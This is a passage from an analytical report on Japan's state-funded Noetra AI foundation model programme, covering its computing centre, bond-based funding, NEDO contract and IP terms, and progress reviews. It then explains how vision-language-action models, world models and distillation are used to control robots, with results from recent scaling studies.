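Two other details make Sakai more plausible. SoftBank had earlier announced an initial capacity of about 150 megawatts for the site, close to the 140 that Noetra needs. *SoftBank leads Japan's sovereign AI push, with Foxconn eyeing the compute backbone* (Tu, 2026) also described the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, Sharp's parent company, as a likely infrastructure partner. KDDI's new centre is also in Sakai, so a report that mentions only the city could refer to either building. Noetra does not appear to have confirmed a site or changed its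 timetable by early December 2026.

The schedule allows fourteen months for construction, from April 2027 to June 2028. That is fast for a new building of this size but more realistic for fitting out an existing one, which may be another sign that the plan involves the old factory. Tom's Hardware expects the centre to start up in phases, so June may be when the first racks start running, with all 27,500 chips in use later.

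The timetable leaves little room for delay because NEDO's interim goal, the multimodal model, is due nine months after the centre opens. If the opening slipped by six months, Noetra would have to do almost all the training for that model on rented machines. By the arithmetic above, it could still train a mixture-of-experts model, but with less video and fewer trial runs.

At a constant 140 megawatts, the centre would use about 1.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, a little over 0.1% of Japan's consumption. METI justified the programme partly by the need to save energy, so it has a reason to prefer designs with few active parameters.

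### How large the centre will be by 2028

No existing computer in Japan is comparable. According to IDC, the centre's theoretical speed with 8-bit numbers is at least 30 times that of ABCI 3.0. Nvidia's ratings give a ratio of about 40. With 16-bit numbers, the ratio falls to about 18, because Nvidia has improved its chips most for the shorter formats. How much of the advantage Noetra gets will depend on how well its engineers can train with less precise numbers. FugakuNEXT, a supercomputer that the research institute RIKEN is building with Fujitsu and Nvidia, may rival the centre around 2030.

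The centre is much less exceptional internationally. Existing sites make it hard to accept 台灣產經新聞網's description of it as one of the largest AI computing sites in the world by 2028. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimated in September that Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre, had 946 megawatts of IT power. Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus 2 in the Memphis area of the United States.

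The Colossus 2 figure is for IT power, which covers only the computing equipment. Nvidia's 140 megawatts of "data center capacity" probably also includes cooling and some reserve, since it works out to 366 kilowatts per rack, which seems high for the racks alone. If a fifth of the capacity goes to cooling and other overheads, Noetra's centre would have about 112 megawatts of IT power, less than an eighth of what Colossus 2 had almost two years earlier. The gap in computing speed should be smaller, because Rubin chips do more work per watt than the older chips in Colossus 2.

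Other companies are also getting the same chips sooner. *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Rubin racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle in July 2026. The data centre company Nscale plans to install many of these racks for Microsoft in West Virginia from late 2027, according to an announcement carried by AAP, the Australian news agency. Nscale says the site's power supply could grow to more than eight gigawatts, nearly 60 times Noetra's 140 megawatts, but has not said it will use all of that power. Nvidia plans to have newer chips on sale by 2028.

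Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. If that continues, the computing power sold each quarter will be almost six times as large when Noetra's centre opens in June 2028 as it was when Nvidia announced the centre in July 2026. The centre's 27,500 chips would then make up about a sixth as large a share of new capacity as they would have in July 2026. The centre's exact rank depends on which other projects finish on time, but it will almost certainly be well below the top.

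A low rank would not stop Noetra from training a trillion-parameter model. It would matter more for how good the model is compared with its rivals, because by 2028 the largest developers will be able to use many times more computing power than Noetra on each model and on the experiments before it.

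## The public money and its conditions

The government has budgeted 387.3 billion yen (about $2.4 billion) for the first year of Noetra's programme only. The five-year total of about 1 trillion yen comes from press reports such as News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* (Chen, 2026) reported that later funding depends on progress. NEDO set no five-year total in its call for proposals. It asked applicants to estimate their needs for each year up to fiscal 2030 and warned that it could cut the budget or change or stop the work.

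If the total reaches 1 trillion yen, 612.7 billion yen remains for the last four years, an average of about 153 billion yen a year, which is about 60% less than in the first year. This drop is odd because construction of the computing centre, the project's largest known purchase, doesn't begin until April 2027, the start of the second fiscal year. METI passes the money to NEDO as a grant, and NEDO's first contract runs until March 2028, so some of the first-year money may pay for second-year work. Neither NEDO nor Noetra appears to have published a spending plan.

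Noetra will receive only part of the 387.3 billion yen. NEDO capped the fiscal 2026 budget for a single proposal at 383.4 billion yen, and Noetra has to share its award with AIST. The remaining 3.9 billion yen may cover NEDO's own costs, including a separate contract for research on technology trends and monitoring of the project. METI's evaluation plan has 387.3 billion yen on one page and 378.3 billion on another, probably because someone reversed two digits.

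The first year's 387.3 billion yen could contribute at most about 14 million yen ($87,000) to each of the planned centre's 27,500 chips. The actual amount would be lower, because the same money has to pay for engineers, rented computers, data and AIST's research. The chips also need processors, networking and a building. Later budgets or private investors could add to the sum, but Honda and the other founders did not say who would pay for the centre when they announced it.

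### Borrowing against a future carbon price

The first year's money almost certainly comes from "GX Economy Transition Bonds", which the government sells to finance Japan's move to a low-carbon economy. It plans to issue 20 trillion yen of them over ten years, according to Climate Integrate's *Japan's Spending Plan for Climate and Energy 2026* (2026), an independent analysis of the budget. The government plans to repay the bonds from charges on fossil fuels and emissions (carbon pricing), most of which it will collect later.

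The budget seems at first to point to a different source. In their December 2025 notes, Finance Ministry officials listed the foundation model under a 1.2-trillion-yen framework for AI and semiconductors, which has bonds of its own. But METI's budget tables for the government's energy accounts show where the money goes:

1. The government raises 1,048.4 billion yen from transition bonds for its energy account.
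2. It moves 387.3 billion yen from there to the AI and semiconductor account, under the heading of the low-carbon transition.
3. METI gives NEDO a grant for the programme.
4. NEDO pays Noetra and AIST under contract.

The transfer in the second step equals the programme's budget exactly. The four spending lines under the transition heading in the energy account total 1,026.3 billion yen, nearly all of the bond income, which leaves little room for another source of funding. The Ministry of Finance's summary, *「8.3兆円」の内訳*, groups the transition bonds with the AI and semiconductor bonds as "bridging bonds", which the government sells so that it can spend money before the matching revenue arrives.

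This helps explain why the official case for the model gives so much space to energy. The bonds exist to pay for the low-carbon transition, so METI needs an energy reason for the project even if it finds the industrial reasons sufficient. NEDO required applicants' work to help reduce Japan's carbon dioxide emissions. The winner must set a target for the project's effect on emissions and be able to measure the result. Large emitters must also set targets for 2030, have an outside body verify their progress and, if they fall short, either buy carbon credits or explain why. Companies that emitted less than 200,000 tonnes in fiscal 2022 have lighter duties. Noetra should be in this group, since it didn't exist then.

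METI expects AI to help cut emissions by about 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035. It took Japan's fiscal 2023 emissions and applied percentages that it derived from International Energy Agency reports:

| Sector | Emissions (million tonnes) | Expected cut from AI | Result (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 340 | 9.6% | 32.6 |
| Transport | 190 | 4.0% | 7.6 |
| Buildings | 310 | 6.8% | 21.1 |

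The total of 61 million tonnes is far more than the computing centre would emit. The centre's electricity would account for about half a million tonnes a year at around 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, roughly Japan's average. But METI's estimate covers all use of AI in these sectors, including factories that save energy with American or Chinese models. It therefore supports using AI in factories but is little help in judging what Noetra's model would add.

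Climate Integrate counted 4.7 trillion yen of climate and energy spending for fiscal 2026. It classed AI and semiconductors under energy efficiency, where their allocation more than tripled in a year. Renewable energy received 3% of the total, or about 140 billion yen, little more than a third of the first-year budget for Noetra's programme. Climate Integrate also reported falling investor demand for the transition bonds that the government sells under a separate climate label. Weak demand could make the use of climate bonds for AI harder to defend, though it would not necessarily cut Noetra's funding, because the government can raise money in other ways.

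### A call with room for one winner

NEDO gave applicants just over four weeks to submit proposals and held one online briefing, on 31 March 2026. Outside experts were to judge the proposals in late May, and NEDO's own contract committee was to do so in mid-June. NEDO does not appear to have published the number of bidders.

The rules made it unlikely that many groups would bid. NEDO refused partial proposals, so each bid had to cover the language model, the multimodal work and the preparation for physical AI, and include both a developer and a research network. NEDO also assessed each team's experience of training foundation models from scratch. Few Japanese groups could meet all these requirements in a month unless they had started earlier, as Noetra's founders had. The cap for one proposal was 99% of the programme's budget, which left almost no money for a second winner.

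### What NEDO pays for and what it owns

The money legally pays for commissioned research, though Asia Times called it "subsidies". NEDO hires Noetra to do research on NEDO's behalf, pays the approved costs in full and takes ownership of much of what the research produces. Under a subsidy such as GENIAC's, a company usually pays part of the cost of its own project and keeps the result.

NEDO's contract terms for Noetra cover construction, the purchase or hire of machines, researchers' pay, electricity, computer time and outside services. NEDO normally adds 10% for overheads, so 100 billion yen of direct costs would bring Noetra 110 billion yen. The terms include no allowance for profit. NEDO calculates most pay from a table of standard rates, but it can use a researcher's actual salary if that salary is above the highest rate in the table, which may help Noetra employ expensive AI specialists.

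Noetra should normally keep subcontracts and joint work below half of the contract's value. But computer hire is a separate cost category, so the limit does not seem to restrict what Noetra can pay SoftBank or another company for computing. As a public institute, AIST is normally not allowed to pass its share on to private companies.

Any equipment that Noetra buys with the money belongs to NEDO if it costs at least 500,000 yen and has a legal service life of a year or more. That would include the Rubin chips. NEDO and Noetra would have to agree during the project on what happens to them afterwards. When the programme ends in March 2031, the first chips would have been running for less than three years and could still be useful.

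If SoftBank or another company instead built the centre and charged Noetra for using it, that company would own the chips, and the public money would pay for a service. Nobody has announced which arrangement Noetra will use. This is one of the largest open questions for taxpayers, because IDC thinks most of the money is probably for computing capacity.

The terms do not require the shareholders to match the state's funding. METI wants to measure how much the participants invest in related work during the programme, but as of April it had not set a target. Noetra's total capital is not public, so the private share of the cost is unknown. Shareholders will also have expenses that NEDO's contract may not cover, such as adapting the model to their robots and building it into their products.

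### Ownership of the inventions

Japanese companies that do research for the state can usually keep the resulting patents, under a rule modelled on the American Bayh-Dole Act. NEDO is not applying this rule to Noetra's part of the programme. It argues that the model will do most good as social infrastructure that many Japanese businesses can use, and that no single company should have exclusive control.

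Noetra applies for patents in its own name, and NEDO refunds the application costs. Once a patent is registered, Noetra transfers it to NEDO free of charge. Noetra must also hand over the copyright in software, databases and manuals, and any know-how that NEDO designates after consulting Noetra. To use these rights in a product, Noetra must apply to NEDO for a licence. NEDO will grant one if the plan benefits the economy and Noetra has the skills and money to carry it out.

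An exception called a "priority right" could weaken the infrastructure argument. Noetra, or a company it names, can request this right to use a particular invention. While the right lasts, normally up to five years, NEDO will not license the invention to anyone else except existing licensees. NEDO can extend the period if the holder needs longer to recover an investment, and it can shorten the period or refuse the request. A shareholder could therefore gain a head start over its competitors from publicly funded work. How often that happens will depend on how strictly NEDO handles the requests.

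The contract terms don't mention model weights by name. They cover copyright in programs and databases, but weights are numbers produced by training and may not count as either. NEDO could probably secure its control over the weights by designating them as know-how.

NEDO's terms for AIST's exploratory research, however, do not require the transfer of inventions. The usual rule applies, so AIST and its partners can keep their patents. NEDO wants to give these researchers more freedom to develop their ideas. But if Noetra's model came to depend on a method that a university had patented, Noetra might need the university's permission as well as NEDO's.

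### Who may have the weights

NEDO requires the winner to supply the trained weights widely to companies in Japan that develop or use AI models. In the proposal that NEDO accepted, Noetra and AIST promised to keep doing so after the programme ends.

A release limited to Japan is narrower than the usual open-weight release. To keep it "within Japan", Noetra would presumably need to check who is requesting access and make users accept conditions. It has not published a licence or a price, or explained whether the Japanese subsidiary of a foreign company would qualify, so it is not yet clear how open the model will be.

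Participants must also follow Japan's export law, the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. It requires a permit from METI to send controlled technology abroad, or to share it with a foreign visitor or a resident under strong foreign influence. An email, a training session or a joint research project can count as sharing. Some technologies are on a control list because of their specifications, and others need a permit only if there is a risk of military use. NEDO can cancel the contract if a participant breaks these rules.

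The rules could affect ordinary business. For example, a Japanese manufacturer that sells a robot to a factory in Thailand with a small version of Noetra's model on board has exported the model's weights. Akazawa's June remark about business overseas suggests that METI does not intend to keep the model entirely in Japan. But Noetra's licence will have to allow such sales, and the seller will have to check whether it needs a permit. AIST must make the same check when it shares controlled technology with its research partners in Europe and North America.

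### The checks on progress

METI's governing board sets and revises the programme's goals. NEDO has a technical committee that advises on plans and staffing. It has a separate committee of outside experts for the stage gate, the review that determines whether the project continues. These experts judge the models whose weights Noetra supplies and compare them with developments elsewhere.

NEDO's basic plan provides for a stage gate every year, but METI's evaluation plan calls for a check-in each quarter and a stage gate every six months. One of the two gates each year is for approving the request for the next year's budget, and the other is for approving the release of the money. METI intends to publish the results, except for confidential material, but appears not to have published any by early December 2026.

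The main dates are:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 2028 | NEDO's first contract ends |
| June 2028 | The computing centre is due to open |
| March 2029 | Mid-term goal: a model that can reason across text, images, video and sound and supply synthetic data |
| March 2031 | Final goal: a model that can also reason about physical space and the properties of objects |

The order of these dates makes it harder to stop the project in time to save money. NEDO has to decide on a new contract before the centre opens and a year before the mid-term goal. If the government spreads the remaining 612.7 billion yen evenly, it will have allocated about 70% of the total by March 2029. The project could be stopped earlier at one of the yearly gates, but that decision would have to be based on interim models.

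They also have few fixed standards to apply, because NEDO has left the benchmarks open to yearly revision. This is sensible, since a good score can become ordinary within months. But the committee could also lower the target, and METI would be embarrassed to cancel a project that it has called key to its robot strategy. Publishing each year's target before Noetra starts training, along with the best open-weight models' scores on the same tests, would make a failure harder to hide.

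METI's April plan calls for major AI conferences to accept 30 papers from the joint research in fiscal 2026 and 60 in fiscal 2028. The first target looks ambitious, since the research began in July and the fiscal year ends in March. Meeting the targets would show that AIST's network is doing good science, but it would be weak evidence about whether a factory should use the model.

The target for fiscal 2030 is closer to the programme's purpose. METI wants Noetra's model to be used by at least 80% of Japanese companies that are putting physical AI into practice and receive a certain level of state support. Companies can use it either by building on it or by training with its synthetic data. The ministry could reach 80% by requiring companies to use the model as a condition of that support, even if companies spending their own money chose something else. Use among unsupported companies would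 be a better test.

### The next budget

METI will need more money for the programme in fiscal 2027. Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* reported on 20 August that the ministry's budget request would include 1,434.2 billion yen for physical AI, semiconductor production and other purposes. METI submitted the full request for 7.8 trillion yen on 31 August, according to The Star's *Ministry seeks unprecedented US$49bil budget* (2026).

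Neither report has a separate figure for Noetra's programme. The average of 153 billion yen a year would be about a tenth of the 1,434.2 billion. The request as a whole is about 2.5 times the previous year's, partly because METI has included spending it would normally have sought later in the year. It did so because Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants ministries to stop relying on supplementary budgets. The size of the request therefore isn't good evidence that Noetra will get more. The government's draft budget, usually settled in late December, will give the first firm sign of how much it intends to pay in the second year.

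### The sums in comparison

The Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* puts the government's whole AI budget for fiscal 2026 at 502.7 billion yen, and this project takes 77% of it. The whole AI budget for fiscal 2025 was 196.9 billion yen. The government hopes for much more spending on physical AI in the long run. Asia Times reported a projection of 10.5 trillion yen in public and private investment by 2040, about ten times the reported total for Noetra's programme.

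Japan's funding looks small beside the spending of the largest American developers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in February 2026 that it expected capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion that year. At that rate, it would spend Japan's five-year total of about $6.2 billion in less than two weeks. Alphabet's spending also supports its search engine, video service and cloud customers, so the gap in money for developing models is smaller, though still very wide. Japan's funding could pay for a serious specialised laboratory, but not for computing power on Google's scale.

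Other governments have generally spent less on a single model. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, asked parliament for 10.1 trillion won (roughly 1.1 trillion yen) to spend on AI in 2026, but that covers the whole field, from computing to training workers. The Korean project for national foundation models has a budget of about 530 billion won (around 60 billion yen). It began with five competing teams, and the government dropped two after the first review in January 2026. Britain's Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million (around 110 billion yen) to support AI companies and research.

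Noetra's programme could therefore cost more than 15 times as much as the Korean model project. Some of the difference may come from the computing centre, and the two governments count costs differently. South Korea can also remove a weak team and still have others to fund. If Noetra fails a stage gate, NEDO can change the programme's goals, cut its budget or end the work, but it has no second team ready to take over.

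## How AI models control machines, and what a very large model adds

The models that move robots today are much smaller than the one Noetra reportedly plans. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model from Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, with about 5 billion parameters, or half a per cent of a trillion. A very large model therefore has to help robots in some other way, such as planning their work or producing training data for the small models that move them.

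### From camera image to movement

A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. According to *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026), Google established this type of model with RT-2 in July 2023.

Suppose a robot arm has to sort metal parts, and its instruction is "put the brass fittings in the left tray". With a model like RT-2, the process is roughly this:

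1. A camera takes a picture of the workbench.
2. The model's vision encoder turns the picture into tokens, each a long list of numbers that represents a small area of the image. The words of the instruction become tokens too.
3. The model processes all the tokens together, layer by layer, as a chatbot would. Its pretraining on captioned pictures lets it connect the words "brass fitting" with the right patch of the image.
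4. The model writes a row of numbers instead of a sentence. Lee's example is "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The second, third and fourth numbers set the gripper's position, the next three its rotation, and the last one how far it opens.
5. The arm moves a few centimetres, the camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again. One part may take dozens of rounds.

To learn the fourth step, a model needs recordings of robot movements and the matching images. Google's staff remotely operated 13 robots for 17 months and recorded more than 130,000 tasks. RT-2 got its other knowledge from general pretraining. In one test, it moved a Coke can to a photo of Taylor Swift, although she appeared in none of the robot recordings. The basic reason to expect a large general model to help robots is that it may supply knowledge that nobody has recorded on a robot.

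Generating movements one number at a time is slow, so most newer models generate a short series of movements, called an *action chunk*, all at once. In Physical Intelligence's model, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters processes the images and the instruction, and a network with 860 million parameters, called the "action expert", produces the chunk.

The action expert learns by a method called *flow matching*. Engineers take a recorded chunk A and mix it with random noise ε:

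A_τ = (1 − τ) × ε + τ × A

τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recording). The network receives the mixture, the images, the instruction and the arm's current position, and learns to predict A − ε, the change that leads from the noise to the recording. For example, if the recording turns a joint by 10 degrees and the noise is −2, the halfway mixture is 4 and the correct prediction is 12. When the robot is working, there is no recording, so the network starts from noise and moves towards an answer in a few steps. If it starts at −2 and correctly predicts 12, four steps of 3 degrees bring it to 10.

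The noise lets the network produce different movements for the same task instead of averaging them. If some operators gripped a fitting from the left and others from the right, the average movement might drive the gripper straight into the fitting. With flow matching, some noise leads to a complete movement from the left, and other noise leads to one from the right.

### Planners, controllers and world models

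Sorting a whole box of parts involves many separate movements, so developers often divide the work between two models. A *planner* chooses the next small job, such as "pick up the fitting nearest the edge", and a *controller* turns that job into movement. The planner can take seconds to decide, while the controller may have to supply 30 to 50 commands a second. The robot's motor electronics then correct each joint at an even faster rate.

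Physical Intelligence uses the same architecture for both. A person can talk the robot through an unfamiliar job, such as putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, and engineers then train the planner on those spoken instructions. Google has separate models. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a model for understanding video, using software tools and coordinating several robots. Google released it on the same day as Gemini Robotics 2, which controls the robot's body.

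A test by the Chinese robot company Galbot shows how much a good planner can add. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) pairs GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, with π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model. The combined system attempted ten simulated two-armed tasks from the RoboDojo benchmark five times each. π0.5 proposed 50 movements at a time, and Astra either approved the first few or substituted a short correction.

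The pair completed 48% of the attempts. Astra alone completed 26%, and π0.5 alone would complete about 16%, calculated from published results on the same mix of tasks. Adding a general model therefore roughly tripled the controller's success rate, although Astra supplied only 14% of the pair's movements.

Some robots also use a *world model*, which predicts how a scene will change, including in response to an action. In the sorting example, it could take the current picture and the words "put the fitting in the left tray" and generate a picture of how the bench should look a moment later. The controller then moves the robot to make the scene match that picture. The picture can show details that the words leave out, such as which end of the fitting to grip. Physical Intelligence uses this method with a world model built on a 14-billion-parameter image generator.

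Other world models take a proposed movement as input and predict its result. Software can then compare several movements and reject any that would knock over a neighbouring part. A developer can also turn a video model into a controller, since a model that predicts video has already learned something about how objects move. One example is *Praxis-1*, an open-weight model from Runway, a company best known for video generation.

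### Noetra's three steps

The joint release from Honda and the other founders sets out three steps. The last column below gives a plausible use in the sorting example, which the founders do not discuss:

| Date | Model | Abilities the founders list | Possible use in sorting parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| In phases from fiscal 2026 | Reasoning foundation model | Advanced Japanese, logical reasoning, following instructions | Turn a supervisor's order into a list of jobs |
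| By fiscal 2028 | "Omni-modal" foundation model | Text, images, video and sound together | Check which parts remain and notice a failed grip |
| Fiscal 2030 | "Real-world Native AI" | Spatial awareness and physical properties | Predict that a part will slip or fall |

In its project summary, NEDO calls the last kind of model a "world foundation model" and hopes for AI that can recognise, reproduce and predict the real world. The first two steps therefore lead to a planner and the third to a world model. The published goals do not mention motor commands. NEDO's basic plan for the programme describes Noetra's model as the foundation for "company models" in physical AI, so robot makers such as FANUC and Yaskawa would presumably build the controllers themselves.

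This order leaves the knowledge that robots most lack until last. Physical Intelligence skipped the first two steps by starting with Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model that already handled text and images, and moving straight to robot recordings. Noetra wants a Japanese model at every stage, so it has to do the general work first. NEDO asks for work on real-world tasks and ways to test them but sets no separate date for that work, so some robot experiments may start before fiscal 2030.

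### Why the large model cannot sit in the robot

The memory that a model's weights take up is simple to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, 1 terabyte at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits. Engineers can round the parameters to fewer bits after training, but the model becomes less accurate if they use too few.

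Robot computers have far less memory than that. The news site AIAIAI.FYI reports in *Robotics & physical AI* that π0.5 ran out of memory on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small robot computer with 8 gigabytes. Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company, cut the model by 60% to make it fit, and says the smaller versions scored higher on three benchmarks. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, on sale since 2025, has 128 gigabytes, about a quarter of what a trillion parameters need at 4 bits.

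Speed is also a problem. For every token it writes, a computer has to read all the active parameters from memory, and Jetson AGX Thor reads about 273 gigabytes a second. Suppose that a trillion-parameter model somehow fitted on it at 8 bits per parameter. A row of eight numbers like RT-2's would then take:

| Model | Data read per token | Time for eight numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, one trillion parameters | 1,000 GB | 29 seconds |
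| Mixture-of-experts, 40 billion active | 40 GB | 1.2 seconds |
| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 5 GB | 0.15 seconds |

A robot arm that paused for 29 seconds between movements of a few centimetres would be useless in a factory, and a pause of 1.2 seconds would still be slow. Only the small model is nearly fast enough for continuous control.

The large model can run on a server, however. Google ran RT-2 in a data centre and sent the commands to the robot over a network. Physical Intelligence now offers its newest models to customers in the same way. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) reports that most of the company's showcased customers ran their robots from the cloud and that some had trouble with network connections. A factory could avoid that trouble with a server on site, which would also keep its camera images in the building.

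*ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) went furthest in this direction. It connected a newly trained action network to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with 552 billion parameters. The system ran only the first half of the large model's layers and passed the resulting numbers to the action network instead of generating text.

With four Nvidia H200 chips, the system produced an action chunk in 216 milliseconds, compared with 115 milliseconds for a 2-billion-parameter model on one chip. A chunk of 30 movements lasts 600 milliseconds at 50 movements a second, so the next chunk can arrive before the robot runs out of commands. Four H200s have 564 gigabytes of memory in total, just enough to hold a trillion parameters at 4 bits each. A model of Noetra's reported size could therefore help steer an arm from a nearby server, but using four data-centre chips for one or a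 few arms would be hard to justify when a small model performs nearly as well.

### How a large model can teach a small one

NEDO mainly wants Noetra's model to be the "teacher" that Tamba described, as a source of synthetic data and a base for companies' smaller models. Engineers call this kind of teaching *distillation* and commonly do it in two ways.

In one, the teacher writes the student's training examples. It could produce 10,000 versions of a sorting order with the correct list of jobs for each, or label pictures of worn and dirty fittings. Engineers usually filter the results, because the student would otherwise learn the teacher's mistakes too.

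The other way uses the teacher's probabilities. Shown a picture of a scratched fitting, the teacher might put 70% on brass, 25% on steel and 5% on plastic. An ordinary label would only be "brass". Training adjusts the student to reduce the gap between the two sets of probabilities:

gap = Σ p_i × log(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i is the probability that the teacher gives to answer i, and q_i is the student's. If the student puts 50% on brass and 25% on each of the others, the gap is 0.16, and it falls to zero when the two agree. The teacher's probabilities also show the student that brass is easy to confuse with steel and hard to confuse with plastic, so the student learns more from each example than it would from a label.

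Companies can use the first method with any model whose developer permits it. The second needs the model's full probabilities, which closed services often withhold. Noetra plans to release its model's weights within Japan, which would allow both methods.

Robot developers already use general models to help train robot models, but fairly small ones. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Xiaomi Robotics, 2026) describes a robot model that the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi trained on more than 100,000 hours of recorded hand movements. People made the recordings with handheld grippers, and each short clip needed a description of what happened in it. Xiaomi used Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, to label all the clips in about two weeks. A better model might write better labels, but this important part of the training did not require a trillion parameters or a Japanese model.

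A large model may be more valuable for demonstrating whole tasks. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Joint Research Team, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra's control of simulated robots. On one set of long tabletop tasks, the model succeeded more than 97% of the time and used about a million tokens per attempt, which the paper prices at roughly one dollar. Google's staff took 17 months to record 130,000 demonstrations. Generating the same number with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $130,000 at that price. Each attempt took nearly an hour, but many simulations can run at once.

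A student model that learned from such demonstrations could repeat the movements without the hour of computation. *VICTR* (2026), a study of robots that learn from examples in their instructions, recommends using the most advanced models to train smaller ones in this way, so that they can run on local computers with little delay. But OpenAI's terms restrict customers from training competing models on its output, and Tamba warned about this kind of dependence on a foreign teacher model.

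Distillation cannot pass on skills that the teacher model lacks, such as judging grip and weight. A simulator can generate training data for these skills, but the data is only as accurate as the simulator's model of friction and contact.

### Tests of model size

Yu and colleagues made the most direct test of whether a larger general model improves a robot. They attached the same design of action network to models with between 2 and 552 billion parameters, left the general models unchanged, and trained only the added parts on the same demonstrations. The success rates, in per cent, include these:

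| Simulated test | 2 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion | 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop tasks, 5 demonstrations each | 39.4 | 60.6 | 61.2 | 77.4 |
| The same tasks, 50 demonstrations each | 85.6 | 88.6 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| Tabletop tasks with changed objects or surroundings | 23.3 | 31.3 | 30.1 | 45.1 |
| Unfamiliar kitchens, 100 demonstrations each | 42.8 | 45.6 | 43.3 | 54.9 |

The largest model helped most when demonstrations were scarce or conditions had changed. With 50 demonstrations per task, its lead over the 32-billion-parameter model disappeared. A factory that handles thousands of different parts, with few recordings of each, is closer to the case where demonstrations are scarce, so this is good evidence for Noetra's supporters.

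It is weaker evidence about size itself. In the kitchens, increasing the size from 2 to 32 billion parameters made almost no difference, but the DeepSeek model did about ten percentage points better. The smaller models came from Nvidia and from Alibaba's Qwen family. DeepSeek's model was about a year newer than Qwen's and received more than twice as many tokens for each observation, so some of its advantage probably came from better training and more detailed images. A Noetra model with twice as many parameters but weaker pretraining might do worse than DeepSeek's, which Japanese companies can already download.

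Yu and colleagues also had a real two-armed robot pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it in. Besides the 2-billion-parameter model and DeepSeek's, they tried the vision-language part of π0.5, a small model that Physical Intelligence had already trained on a large amount of robot data:

| General model behind the robot | Charger in a familiar position | Charger or socket moved | Median time to insert the plug |
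|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 4 of 10 | 5 of 15 | 86 seconds |
| π0.5, with earlier robot training | 8 of 10 | 7 of 15 | 81 seconds |
| 552 billion parameters | 9 of 10 | 8 of 15 | 58 seconds |

The last two rows differ by a single success in each setting, which could easily be chance. With robot data, a small model was almost as reliable as a general model more than a hundred times its size. But the large model was clearly faster at the delicate part of the job, so combining robot data with a large model may well work better than either alone.

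### Tests of robot data

Xiaomi compared the effects of adding data and adding parameters in the same experiment. Its engineers trained models on up to 20,000 hours of the handheld-gripper recordings, then trained all of them further on robots. They tested the models on four jobs, including putting away shoes and packing a bag, in rooms and with objects that were new to the models.

| Parameters | Hours of recordings | Success rate |
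|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | none | 26% |
| 5 billion | about 2,500 | 53% |
| 5 billion | about 20,000 | 75% |
| 2.6 billion | about 20,000 | 61% |
| 10.5 billion | about 20,000 | 79% |

Xiaomi Robotics concluded that data was the main bottleneck, mostly because extra data reduced errors in predicted movements more than extra parameters did. The success rates support this conclusion less clearly. From 2,500 to 20,000 hours of data, each doubling raised the success rate by about 7 percentage points on average, while each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 9. Both gains were shrinking by the end, with the last doubling of data adding 6 points and the last doubling of size adding 4.

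The largest gain came from having any such recordings at all. The model never put the shoes away without them, but succeeded 75% of the time with 20,000 hours of them. For Noetra, this suggests a moderately large model with good movement data would be more useful than a huge one without it. The experiment tested models only up to about 10 billion parameters, so it doesn't show what happens at a hundred times that size.

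Other researchers agree that data is scarce. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of world models for robots, describes how performance depends on model size and data as largely an open question in robotics, because good recordings of robots handling objects are hard to get. *Mind to Hand* (2025) attributes the scarcity to physical constraints and the cost of labelling. Language models can train on trillions of tokens of text that people wrote for other reasons, but people rarely record the forces in their fingers as they work.

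The amount of recorded data is growing quickly. In January 2026, *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* described about 20,000 hours of recordings from nine kinds of robot as a massive dataset, and by July Xiaomi was using five times as much. Much of the difference comes from Xiaomi's handheld grippers, which a person can carry into a shop or a factory without bringing a robot.

### A general model at the controls

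GPT-6 Astra can control a robot without special robot training. OpenAI has not published the model's size, so the results show what a leading general model can do, but not what a given number of parameters adds.

On simple jobs, Astra is already better than the specialised models. The Galbot Team ran ten one-armed tasks from a benchmark called RoboLab, mostly picking up objects and putting them in the right place. Astra, working alone, succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts. π0.5 and a policy model from Nvidia's Cosmos family each succeeded in 18. None of the three models had trained on these tasks.

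With humanlike hands, π0.5 outperformed Astra instead. On ten simulated tasks, such as hanging up a mug and storing tiles, Astra alone scored 16.6 out of 100, while π0.5, which had trained on demonstrations of the tasks, scored 44.2. Together they scored 61.6.

The Joint Research Team then put Astra in charge of eight real robots, with written guidance but no demonstrations:

| Task | Successes |
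|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth, on one of the arms | 2 of 4 |
| Finding the way and searching, on a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug, on three robots | 0 of 11 |

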